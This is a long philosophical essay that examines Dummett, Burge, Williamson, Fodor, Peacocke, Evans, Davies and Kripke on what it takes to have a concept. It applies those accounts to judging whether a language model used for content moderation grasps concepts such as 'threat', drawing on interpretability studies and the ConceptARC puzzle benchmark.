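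A person can sometimes state a sentence's meaning in other words, but he must then understand those words, so some of his knowledge of meaning has to be implicit. In *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (1975), Dummett argued that it makes no sense to credit someone with implicit knowledge of meaning unless he could fully show it in how he uses the language. If two people used a sentence in exactly the same way but meant different things by it, the difference could play no part in communication, and nobody could have learned it from them. If Priya and a colleague would agree about every possible post, the reasons for removing it and what should happen next, then on Dummett's view neither of them grasps anything about threats that the other misses.

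Fodor describes two people who sort shapes identically, one as triangles and the other as closed three-sided figures. They do not agree completely in use as Dummett understood it, because he counted both the grounds people have for a claim and what they take to follow from it. One would justify putting a shape in the pile by mentioning its angles, and the other by mentioning its sides. This reply to the apparent counterexample works only because Dummett's notion of use includes much more than sorting.

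*Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) describes a more recent view by the philosopher Paul Horwich, which is about as close as a developed theory comes to the low standard. On this view, a word gets its meaning from the fact that best explains how people use it overall, which is a tendency to accept certain sentences in certain circumstances. For "threat", this might include a tendency to accept "that's a threat" when a person announces a harm that he will do. To use the word rightly, a speaker needs no special inner state, only the ability to use it roughly as her community does. But Horwich holds that a person accepts a sentence if she reasons and behaves as though it were true, so even this theory requires more than saying "that's a threat" at the right moments.

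### Having a concept while rejecting an inference

The arguments against required inferences begin with people who get something basic wrong. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has many true, ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

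Before seeing the doctor, the patient would not have inferred "it's in a joint" from "it's arthritis", although any dictionary supports the inference. Yet we would naturally say he had a false belief about arthritis. If he had lacked the concept, he could not have been wrong about arthritis, and the doctor would have been changing the subject.

Burge then imagines the man in a different community. His body, his experiences, and everything he says and hears before the appointment are the same, but doctors there also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, and dictionaries define it that way, so it is correct to use the word for the pain in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because he could hardly have picked up the concept from people who do not use it. His dispositions are the same in both communities, but his concepts differ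 because the people around him use the word differently.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that by the early 21st century few philosophers denied Burge's general view that people's surroundings help determine what they think. Some philosophers disagree. McKinsey, for example, holds in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that Burge's argument does not come close to showing what its supporters claim.

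If Burge is right, the low standard has a problem too. The patient misuses "arthritis" but has the concept, so having a concept cannot require using the word correctly in every case. And since the patient behaves identically in the two situations, his own use of the word does not settle which concept he has. That also depends on how the people around him use it.

Williamson goes further than Burge. Philosophers have often supposed that anyone who understands the sentence "every vixen is a female fox" must assent to it. Williamson replies that a competent speaker could reject even "every vixen is a vixen". Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, describes his two examples. The first is Peter, who has an unusual view of the word "every". Logicians normally read "every F is a G" as

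∀x(Fx → Gx),

which is true if there are no Fs. Peter thinks that the sentence also implies that there is at least one F, so he reads it as

∃xFx ∧ ∀x(Fx → Gx).

Spending time on the internet has also convinced him that there are no vixens. When F and G both stand for "vixen", he considers the first part of the second formula false, so he won't accept that every vixen is a vixen.

Stephen's reason is based on vagueness. Some creature in the ancestry of foxes was a borderline vixen, and he thinks "it was a vixen" is neither true nor false. By his logic, "if it was a vixen, it was a vixen" is neither true nor false either. He does not accept the general sentence as true, since it covers this creature too.

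Both men are fluent in English and may know a lot about foxes and logic. Burge thought that his patient only partly understood "arthritis", but Williamson says that Peter and Stephen fully understand their words and have bad theories. A person can make up for an odd belief on one point with ordinary beliefs on many others, so no single sentence can test whether someone understands a word. A speaker needs "sufficiently fluent engagement in the practice" of using the word.

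*Williamson on Conceptual Truth*, a 2006 blog post, objects that Williamson's earlier paper *Conceptual Truth* concentrates on a claim no contemporary philosopher defends, that anyone who understands a conceptual truth knows it. The objection is fair if we want to know what his examples show about inferentialism in general, because a theory that required people to accept most of a concept's central inferences, but none in particular, could be consistent with both examples.

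Fodor denied, for different reasons, that having a concept requires making particular inferences or sorting things. He equated having the concept of a dog with being able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" matter because a girl could think about her grandmother's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, without thinking of them as dogs.

One of his arguments is about how concepts combine. Nobody can sort every dog from everything else, since some dogs died long ago and others are too far away, so a sensible requirement would cover only good examples in good conditions. Likewise, we would not expect someone to recognise a valid form of argument if one premise were half a million words long. But abilities with these limits do not combine as concepts do. Bluebirds are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so someone might be good at recognising both but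 very bad at recognising a bluebird that flies at night. Yet anyone who can think about bluebirds and about flying at night can think about a night-flying bluebird. Similarly, a moderator might recognise clear threats and clear jokes but often misjudge joking threats, even though she can think about them.

He also argued that requiring inferences leads in a circle, even for a word as simple as "and". The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had proposed that to have the concept of conjunction is to find certain inferences compelling because of their form, such as those from "*p* and *q*" to *p* and from *p* together with *q* to "*p* and *q*". Fodor objects that somebody trying to acquire the concept by learning the rule that the inference to "*p* and *q*" is valid if and only if *p* and *q* are both true would already need the concept, because the rule itself uses "and". Rey (2004), in *Fodor's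 ingratitude and change of heart?*, replies that the functional and computational definitions Fodor himself pioneered can easily avoid the circle. The idea is presumably that a system can be organised to go from the two premises to the conclusion without having to represent a rule for doing so.

Rey adds that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the same objections that Fodor raises against sorting. Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, object that Fodor makes thinking prior to doing and so allows for a thinker who never does anything. They argue that in creatures that evolved, thinking is for guiding action. These replies make it harder to treat what a thinker does with a concept as a mere by-product of having it, though neither shows that sorting is sufficient for having the concept.

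### Fewer required inferences do not make correct use enough

These arguments show that some of the demands inferentialists had made are unnecessary, but not that meeting the remaining demands is enough, so they don't support the low standard. Similarly, a person can be fit without running, swimming or cycling, but not without doing any exercise.

Each of the three philosophers also has his own further requirement. Fodor requires the ability to think about the thing as such, which correct sorting does not guarantee. Williamson requires fluent engagement in a practice, and his examples are people who reason elaborately. Burge relies on the patient's general competence and allows that some mistakes are too strange to count as mistakes about what the word usually refers to. For example, a man who sincerely says he had orangutans for breakfast probably means orange juice.

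Inferentialists have several replies to the examples. The one that best fits Burge's patient is that he accepts correction. Once the doctor explains what arthritis is, he drops his claim and looks for another explanation, so he was treating the doctor's knowledge as settling what he had said. Brandom can say that the patient, in claiming to have arthritis in his thigh, committed himself to having an inflamed joint there, whether or not he would have drawn that conclusion. McCullagh notes in *How to Use a Concept You Reject* that Brandom can treat several of Williamson's examples the same way, because Brandom has always allowed that people may not be disposed to make inferences they are obliged to make. Williamson acknowledges this reply but finds Brandom's overall position unsatisfying.

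But Peter does not defer to anyone. He knows what most logicians think and believes they are wrong. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, collects other cases where deference seems absent. When Newton developed the calculus, he had many thoughts about limits and was often right about the limits of particular series. But his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused, and arguably nobody else fully grasped the concept either, so he had no expert to defer to. Judges who had never encountered economic theory may have weighed the expected utility of a precaution against its cost. Greenberg thinks that appealing to deference fails even when people do defer, because it doesn't repair theories designed for thinkers who fully grasp their concepts.

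A critic could say that these descriptions of Newton and the judges are only a convenient way of talking. Greenberg accepts that how we ordinarily describe people cannot settle the matter alone. Still, it would be odd to say that Newton, who invented much of calculus, had no concept of a limit because he could not explain it properly. His example supports dropping the requirement of articulation but not the requirement of inference, since he drew many correct conclusions about limits.

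Wikforss agrees with Williamson that there is no litmus test, but points out that each of his examples, including Peter, comes with a background story. Peter has a theory of "every" and a conspiracy theory about foxes. If someone denied that vixens are female foxes and rejected the related inferences without any reason, few people would call that speaker competent. Williamson answers that the background helps us understand a speaker but is not a condition of his understanding his own words. Wikforss objects that someone could then, in principle, be unorthodox about vixens in every respect, and that there would be no way to distinguish a person with strange beliefs about vixens from one who uses the word to mean something else. She concludes that no particular belief is required, but that a person's beliefs must together make reasonable sense of how she uses the word.

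This seems the best account of the examples. It explains why Peter passes and the speaker without reasons fails, without needing a list of compulsory inferences, which nobody has managed to write. It also suggests how to treat a single bad answer. If a model denies that Dan's post was a threat because Dan never meant to carry it out, the evaluator should ask related questions before deciding what has gone wrong, because the model may be using a narrow legal definition that makes sense of its other answers too. The mistake counts for much more if no interpretation makes sense of its answers.

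Decent people refuse to make some inferences. Dummett's example was "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Those who used it applied it to people because they were German and concluded that they were cruel. Williamson points out that he understands the word, as he must to find it offensive, yet would never reason this way. McCullagh accepts the argument but limits its scope. He distinguishes using a concept directly, to describe someone, from using it to specify what another person has said or thinks. Those who reject the slur use the concept only in the second way, so accepting the inference might still be necessary for the first. A moderator who removes a post for calling somebody a Boche has to know what the writer is implying about Germans, but she can know this without agreeing. Evaluators should therefore test whether a model understands a slur by asking what the writer implied,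 and should not count the model's refusal to draw the conclusion as a failure.

### The parrot and the thermostat

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and switches the heating on when the room falls below, say, 19 degrees. It may do this correctly for twenty years. If having a concept requires only correct use, the thermostat seems to have the concept of cold. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was willing in 1979 to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, though he thought such descriptions are more useful for complicated machines. Most people would reject the low standard rather than accept that a thermostat has a concept.

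A defender of the low standard can reply that the thermostat does only one of the many things that users of the concept do. If someone puts a lamp under it, the strip stays warm and the heating stays off even if the room is cold. Even with a better sensor, it could not do anything with the thought that yesterday was cold or that the soup will be cold by the time Maria arrives. Brandom's parrot likewise does so little with the word "red" that it could make few mistakes.

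The parrot would have to do more than learn extra responses. Its trainer could teach it to squawk "That's coloured" at red things too, but then it would just have two noises for one kind of occasion. It would be more impressive if the parrot learned that crimson is a kind of red, heard that there was something crimson in a closed box, and said without further training that the thing in the box was coloured. It would then be using "red" where there was nothing red to see, in a way nobody had taught it separately.

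Fodor's account of how thoughts combine suggests a similar test for language models. He observes that a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If a model could recognise a threat when Dan threatened Maria but not when Maria threatened Dan, we would suspect that it had learned a familiar sentence pattern rather than what a threat is. A tester could also use the concept in denials, questions, suppositions and combinations such as "joking threat", choosing examples unlikely to appear in the training text.

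There is no exact number of uses at which the parrot objection fails. The objection was that the label has no significance for the creature that produces it. This becomes less plausible as the label makes more difference to what the creature does elsewhere. Suppose the moderating model learns that a post quotes a film and withdraws both its verdict and the advice based on it. Suppose it also stops treating "the ice won't hold you" as a mere warning when it learns that the speaker intends to break the ice. If it does such things reliably with unfamiliar posts, it no longer resembles the parrot in the relevant way. Anyone who still denies it the concept needs a different objection, perhaps about how it produces its answers or whether anybody can hold it to them.

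Nearly everything in that description is an inference, as we should expect on Sellars's view. Janović and Babič explain that he counted only inferring one thing from another as a move in a language. For him, saying "cable car" on seeing one, or stepping off the tracks on hearing the warning, connects the language with the world but is not a move in it. If he was right, a speaker who makes no inferences is hardly using the language.

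The low standard has a narrow version and a wide one. On the narrow version, correct use means sorting things correctly, and the parrot and the thermostat are good counterexamples. The wide version counts everything that competent people do with a concept, including drawing conclusions from it. It avoids both counterexamples because it requires most of inferential mastery. The remaining dispute is whether particular inferences are required and whether a person must be able to state them. The wide version is also closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowing how to use a word, since we would not say that a student of English could use "threat" if she could only point at threats. That is a reply to inferentialists who may say that the low standard avoids the counterexamples only by becoming their own.

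Even so, people often test only for the narrow version. Fodor complains that psychologists routinely assume the test for having a concept is whether a creature can tell things that fall under it from things that don't. Scoring a model on how well it sorts posts is the same kind of test. If Priya's job were also just to press one of two buttons, the record of her presses would show no more than the model's score does. We credit her with the concept of a threat largely because of what we know she can do outside that task.

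## Standards that ask how the correct use is produced

Two people can give the same answers on a test but reach them in different ways. Priya might sort a hundred posts by working out what each writer was conveying, while a colleague copies the verdicts from a list. Some philosophers think this difference matters to whether a person has the concept. They require correct answers to be produced in the right way, but they don't require anyone to state a rule. Peacocke, Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked out the main proposals, and Davies's is the easiest to apply to a neural network.

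### Peacocke on "and"

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke held that what a thinker must do to have a concept makes it the concept it is. He called this the concept's possession condition. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the condition for "and". A thinker has this concept if there is exactly one concept C with which she finds three forms of inference "primitively compelling", and she finds them so because of their form:

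- from *p* together with *q*, to *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q*, to *p*
- from *p* C *q*, to *q*

These three forms are enough to fix when "*p* and *q*" is true, provided that none of them leads from truth to falsehood. The first form then requires "*p* and *q*" to be true whenever both parts are. The second requires it to be false when *p* is false, and the third requires it to be false when *q* is false. Together they settle all four combinations of true and false in the truth table for "and".

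An inference is primitively compelling for a thinker if she finds it compelling, has not derived it from other premises or principles, and need not treat its correctness as depending on anything else. Suppose Priya reads "Dan threatened Maria and Maria paid" and concludes that Maria paid. She meets this standard if she simply sees that the conclusion follows. A trainee who reaches the same conclusion but has to look the inference up in a logic textbook does not meet it. Neither does a man who accepts the inference only because he has already heard that Maria paid, since he is responding to what he knows about Maria and not to the form of the inference. Peacocke gave different conditions for other concepts. For red, a thinker must be disposed, in suitable circumstances, to judge that something she can see is red.

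The word "and" is a favourable case for Peacocke. With most other concepts, he faces the inferentialists' problem of separating the inferences that a concept requires from those that merely accompany it. He proposed that two concepts are different if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, replies with the case of Jones, who blew himself up because he did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. Learning that would have been very informative for Jones, although the two words express one concept. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also rejects the separation, and doubts that primitively compelling inferences are psychologically real. There is disagreement even about logical words. Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, argues that equating a grasp of "if"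 with dispositions to infer by its rules conflicts with how people seem to show that they understand it.

Peacocke later appealed to "implicit conceptions", which *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998) describes as states with content that help to make rational behaviour intelligible. This moved him closer to Evans and Davies, who were interested in the states behind the inferences. In any case, nobody has produced a list of required inferences for "threat" that is as short and as widely accepted as the one for "and".

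It is hard to say whether a language model could find an inference compelling because, as Ludwig notes, Peacocke explains "primitively" but not "compelling". The demand that a thinker respond to the form of an inference is easier to test, because we can keep the form and change the subject. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) mention research on a model that was less willing to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd. The researchers located a part of the network that processed the logical form correctly, but other parts that responded to the subject matter outweighed it. People do something similar when they accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion, so this result alone cannot disqualify the model.

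### Evans's Generality Constraint

Evans's condition is about how thoughts are put together. If someone can think that one thing has a property, she must be able to think the same of any other thing she has a concept of, provided it could have that property. She must also be able to think that the first thing has any other suitable property she has a concept of.

Suppose Priya can think that Dan is angry and that Maria is asleep. Under Evans's constraint, she must also be able to think that Maria is angry and that Dan is asleep, even if she has never had either thought. If she can think about ten people and ten properties, she can think a hundred such thoughts. Once she learns who her new colleague Tomasz is, she can think ten more. Peacocke called this last step the Productivity Principle and argued that both it and the constraint follow from his own account of concepts.

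The constraint explains why we should say that thoughts contain concepts at all. If Priya could think that Dan is angry but couldn't think this of anybody else, we would have no reason to say that she was using a concept of anger, because her thought might be a single undivided response to Dan. If she can also think that other people are angry, and think other things about Dan, she seems to have one ability that she uses whenever she thinks about Dan and another that she uses whenever she thinks about anger.

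But actual thinkers don't fully meet this constraint. A son may be able to think that other men drink too much but not that his father does. Some monkeys may track which members of their troop outrank which others, and act sensibly on what follows from those rankings, without being able to think of a leopard as outranking anyone. Applied strictly, the constraint implies that such monkeys have no concept of rank, even though they reason about it every day. The constraint also needs an exception for nonsense, such as the thought that the number seven is asleep, and people disagree about what counts as nonsense.

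One reply is that grief or loyalty stops the son, and that he has the concepts he would need. This seems right, but it is less plausible for the monkeys, because nothing similar is holding them back. Another reply is to treat the constraint as an ideal that thinkers approach to different degrees. That is more realistic, but we then have to decide how much recombination is enough, and Evans's constraint sets no threshold. The constraint is still useful to evaluators because it gives them a reason to check that a model which recognises Dan's threats to Maria also recognises her threats to him.

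### Tacit knowledge and the lookup table

Evans also wrote about what speakers know without being able to say it. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. We could describe what a speaker understands with a list of a hundred meanings, one for each sentence, or with twenty entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Both descriptions give every sentence the same meaning, but Evans thought that one could be true of a speaker and the other false. If her understanding of a name depends on a single state wherever the name occurs, an injury that destroys that state will leave her unable to understand all ten sentences containing the name. If she has a separate state for every sentence, she could lose any one of those ten and still understand the other nine.

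Davies turned this into a definition, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains and applies to AI. Tacit knowledge of a rule is more than conforming to it but less than having it written down inside, as a conventional computer program might. Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- *Causal systematicity.* When a family of responses shows a common pattern, one mechanism inside the system must be responsible for all of them. Davies called it "a causal common factor".
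- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs in the family must share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

Suppose two machines can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The second adds the units, carries a ten if it needs to, and adds the tens. They give the same answers, but only the second has tacit knowledge of how to carry. Damaging them shows the difference. If we erase the table's entry for 47 + 38, the first machine fails on only that sum. If we break the second machine's carrying step, it answers 75 instead of 85, and it is ten too low on all 4,500 sums whose units add up to ten or more.

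This gives Davies an answer to Quine's question of how to tell which of two equivalent grammars a speaker is tacitly using. If we could interfere with the mechanisms in the speaker's head, the pattern of errors would show which grammar it was. Researchers can do this to a neural network with a precision that isn't possible in a person.

Dummett held that a difference which could never show up in use is not a difference in understanding. Even someone who agrees with him has a reason to look inside the machine, because an evaluator only ever sees a sample of the possible cases. The carrying procedure extends to three-digit numbers with one more step, but the table has no entries for them. We seldom need to check how people add, because hardly anybody could memorise 10,000 sums, but a large language model might be able to.

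The demand for a shared mechanism always applies to a particular set of responses. If the first machine accepts questions in words as well as in digits, a single entry in its table may produce its answers to both "47 + 38" and "forty-seven plus thirty-eight". It is then systematic about this sum but not about addition in general. Before asking whether a model has tacit knowledge connected with threats, we would have to specify which responses should share a mechanism.

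Tacit knowledge is also different from having a concept, as Evans recognized. A rat that fell ill after eating something will avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous will avoid it too, but she can also use her belief for other purposes, such as warning someone or poisoning them. Evans thought tacit knowledge resembles the rat's state. A speaker's tacit grasp of a grammatical rule helps her form and understand sentences but is useful for little else, and she may well have none of the concepts needed to state the rule. So a system could meet all three of Davies's conditions and still fall short of both the Generality Constraint and inferential mastery.

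### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his third condition. In the networks he had in mind, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may share no property that always triggers the same mechanism. Budding thinks he asked for too much. A language model begins by converting each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can serve in place of the identical property that Davies required.

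For the second condition she relies on an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model that could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activity inside the network until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. When they altered the connections there so that the model placed the tower in Rome, the change mostly carried over to other phrasings of the question and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. We would expect this result if the model had drawn all its answers about the tower's location from one stored item.

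Budding describes the evidence as preliminary. The main reason for caution is a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits worked about as well in layers other than the ones the restoration method had picked out. This weakens the argument considerably. Even if the original answers about the tower had several different sources, an edit can change all of them by acting at a point those sources share.

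The experiment also tests only single facts. An item that produces the right answer however one asks about the Eiffel Tower could be one entry in a lookup table. Budding shows that nothing in the design of language models prevents them from meeting a relaxed version of Davies's conditions. Testing whether a model meets them for a concept such as *threat* would take a separate experiment, covering its responses to open threats, veiled threats and questions about who is in danger.

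### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz collect more evidence from research on the internal workings of language models and sort it into three tiers. A model has *conceptual understanding* when it has an internal representation that unites the different ways a thing can appear. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects these representations to encode facts and keeps track of changes. It has *principled understanding* when it replaces memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

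Their main example for the conceptual tier comes from Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. At any moment, the activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers suspect that a network represents a property or object by a direction in this space, called a feature. Because there are many more features than dimensions, the directions overlap. To separate them, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few directions in a much larger set.

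One of the features they found corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated when the bridge was mentioned in different languages, described in phrases such as "the coloured bridge in SF", or shown in pictures. But a feature for bridges in general would also have passed this test, so the researchers checked that its strongest activations came only from the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially increased the feature's activation, the model began to bring every conversation round to the bridge. Asked for the most fattening food at McDonald's, it named the Golden Gate Bridge.

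Brandom would say that a feature like this, however well it labels cats, is not yet a concept. Beckmann and Queloz reply that other parts of the network connect features, for example by adding *mammal* and *furry* when *cat* is active. They point out that, for inferentialists, grasping a concept consists in such connections. But the experiments they cite for these connections mostly concern recalled facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played, rather than what follows from being a cat. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether sparse autoencoders find features that the model really uses.

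One example cited for the second tier is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity, and when they edited its representation of a square, its moves changed to fit the edited board.

A real network has switched from a lookup table to a procedure during training. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches it, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. It added 55 and 71 by making one rotation after the other, and a full turn had the same effect as subtracting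 113. The researchers switched off this mechanism, or everything except it, at various points in training and found that it had formed before the scores jumped. For a while the network contained both the memorised sums and the general method, so an evaluator who looked only at its scores would have missed the method.

The mechanisms in larger models are often messier. An internal study of how Claude 3.5 adds ordinary numbers found several partial methods running side by side. The Othello network seems to depend on many local rules, including one that applies only when somebody has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. Beckmann and Queloz do not think this rules out understanding. They argue that people look for a few simple principles because they cannot hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, and that a language model does not have this limit.

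On Davies's conditions, though, a model that relies on a patchwork of local rules has tacit knowledge of each local rule but not of the general one. This matters in practice because if one mechanism handles all threats, success on some of them is good evidence about the rest. With fifty separate mechanisms, an evaluator may have tested thirty and know nothing about the other twenty.

### Sixteen concepts in 1,600 puzzles

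Both of these papers rely on a narrow range of examples. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sixteen concepts, including *inside and outside*, *same and different* and *count*. Its test, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each concept. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to turn everything inside the yellow box green. The model must then apply the rule to ten new grids and get every cell right. A program built each puzzle from a scene, a way of selecting things in it and an operation to perform on them. People then checked all 1,600 puzzles, and an independent annotator who saw only the puzzles named the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

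The best of the eight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids on average. It scored 83% on *center* but only 36% on *same and different* and 33% on *count*. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, and no other model did better. The researchers tested only models with public weights so that others could repeat the work. The scores therefore don't establish the limit of what AI systems can do.

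Solving all ten grids, which the model did on 23% of the puzzles, is a strict test of whether it had the rule. A solver who knew the rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The model's successes do cluster, however. If it had succeeded or failed on each grid independently at its average rate, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. Most likely, it had the right rule on some puzzles but made mistakes in applying it, and on others it had a different rule that happened to work for some of the grids.

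The number of examples also affects performance. The researchers trained a much smaller network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples for each, it did so on 58.3%. Three examples fit many different rules, so a learner that does not already favour the right one may learn a wrong one.

The researchers then recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity at the end of the third example, when it had enough information to work out the rule, and measured which puzzles it represented in similar ways. They compared each puzzle with two others, one with the same label (its operation or its intended concept) and one with a different label. If the label made no difference, the puzzle with the same label would be the closer match 50% of the time. In the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, puzzles with the same operation,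 such as recolouring or removing, were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for puzzles with the same intended concept. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely changed the result for operations.

This result counts against the assumption that a model which solves a set of *inside* puzzles must have one internal state for *inside* that explains its success on all of them. It does not show that the model lacks the concept of being inside something. A model that has the concept may still group puzzles by operation, because the operation may be the most useful thing to represent when it is about to produce a grid. Grouping by concept was also well above chance.

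The best model used *center* fairly well and *count* badly by the narrow version of the low standard, at least in grids. The puzzles don't test inferential mastery, such as whether the model can infer that a thing inside a box that is inside a room is also inside the room. They also don't test whether the model finds any such inference compelling, as Peacocke would require. They could be used to test something like the Generality Constraint, because the researchers know which parts each puzzle was built from. A model that can recolour what is inside a box and remove what is above a line should be able to remove what is inside the box, and the success rate on such combinations would be worth knowing. On Davies's account, the internal groupings indicate where to look for a shared mechanism, but Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the model relies on these groupings.

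### From finding a representation to showing its use

A model can represent a concept without using it to produce its answers. A clerk's files may let a reader work out every applicant's postcode, even though no decision has ever depended on it. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read a concept off a model's activity even though the model reaches its answers another way.

Changing the representation and watching the output is better evidence, which is why the Othello result is stronger than the one from the grid puzzles. But turning up the bridge feature far beyond its usual level shows only that it can affect what the model writes, not that it does so in ordinary conversation. Switching a feature off is more informative if the model then fails across the whole family of cases and works normally elsewhere. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the feature, because a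 second mechanism may have taken over.

Suppose an evaluator finds a feature in the moderating model that is active for threats, including veiled ones. When she switches it off, the model leaves threats up but still removes spam, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to its verdicts. She should then ask the altered model who is in danger and whether the target ought to be careful. If it answers as well as before, the feature was probably only a label for posts to remove, and whatever the model grasps about threats is represented elsewhere. If its answers about danger go wrong too, the same state contributes to both the sorting and the inferences, which is much closer to what Sellars and Brandom found missing in the parrot.

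## Whether correct answers can show which rule is being followed

An evaluator who can switch off parts of a model may be able to tell how it reaches its answers. Most evaluators can't do this, because the company that owns the model won't give them access to its internals or because the experiments take too long. They have only a list of questions and the model's answers, and any such list fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke based a famous puzzle on this fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

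### The quus function

Suppose Maria has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. (Kripke could have picked a larger number, since everybody's sums stop somewhere.) She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He says that when she used the word "plus" in the past, she meant a function called *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
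- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All of Maria's old answers are correct for both plus and quus, because the two functions differ only on numbers she has never used. She can reply that she is going on as before, but the sceptic wants to know what she was doing before. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's point that a person has given herself "only a finite number of examples" of the function, and Maria never told herself in advance what 68 + 57 should be.

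The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. Kripke invented the word "tabair", which applies to any table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is there. If Maria has never discussed the furniture there, everything she has said about tables is equally consistent with her using "table" to mean "tabair".

Kripke acknowledged that anyone who sincerely believed the sceptic's suggestion would be crazy. Everyone in the debate agrees that Maria should not answer 5, but they disagree about what makes 5 the wrong answer, given everything she has said and done.

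### What past use proves and what it settles

The sceptic claims that Maria's past use does not prove that she meant plus, and makes the further claim that nothing made it true that she meant plus and not quus. If one of two brothers ate the last piece of cake, there may be no proof of which one it was, but there is still a fact about it. The sceptic thinks that what Maria meant is instead like the colour of Hamlet's grandmother's eyes, about which there is no fact because Shakespeare never wrote anything that settles it.

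To rule out ordinary ignorance, he lets Maria remember her past perfectly and gives her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might be relevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If she still cannot point to anything that made her mean plus, he concludes that there was nothing to find. The same argument applies to every other word and speaker, and tomorrow it will apply to what she means today. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to avoid it.

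He set two conditions for an answer. It must identify something that picks out addition for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever add. It must also show why Maria is justified in answering 125, not just why she is likely to give that answer.

If the claim about facts is true, it applies to Priya as much as to the moderating model, so nobody can use it to deny concepts only to models. The claim about evidence affects evaluators more directly, and it could be true even if the sceptic is wrong about the facts.

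### Dispositions

The most widely discussed answer relies on what Maria would have said. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but she would have answered 125 if somebody had. In the same way, a glass that nobody has dropped would break if it fell. On this view, she meant plus because she was disposed to give sums and not "quums".

One difficulty is that Maria has no disposition to add numbers with more digits than she could read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are not limited in this way. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being any different from how it is now, whereas Maria might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could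 also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not show that she has the potential to become world champion.

The chief objection to the view that people mean whatever function they are disposed to compute is that it counts regular mistakes as correct answers. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but on this view he is computing an unusual function without error.

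In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers a person is disposed to give in normal situations, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted, and would not change after checking. This may exclude many of Smith's mistakes. However, the sceptic can agree that Maria reliably answers 125 when clear-headed and still insist that she meant quus and is reliably wrong. To rule this out, it seems Warren would have to define normal situations partly by what Maria means, which is what he set out to explain.

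Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, adds that a disposition determines what someone will do but does not guide her. He therefore thinks that dispositions cannot explain what it is to follow a rule for using a word. They might still explain what a mental state represents, because people do not follow rules in order to have mental states. Dispositions might likewise explain what a state inside the moderating model represents, without settling whether the model follows the company's policy.

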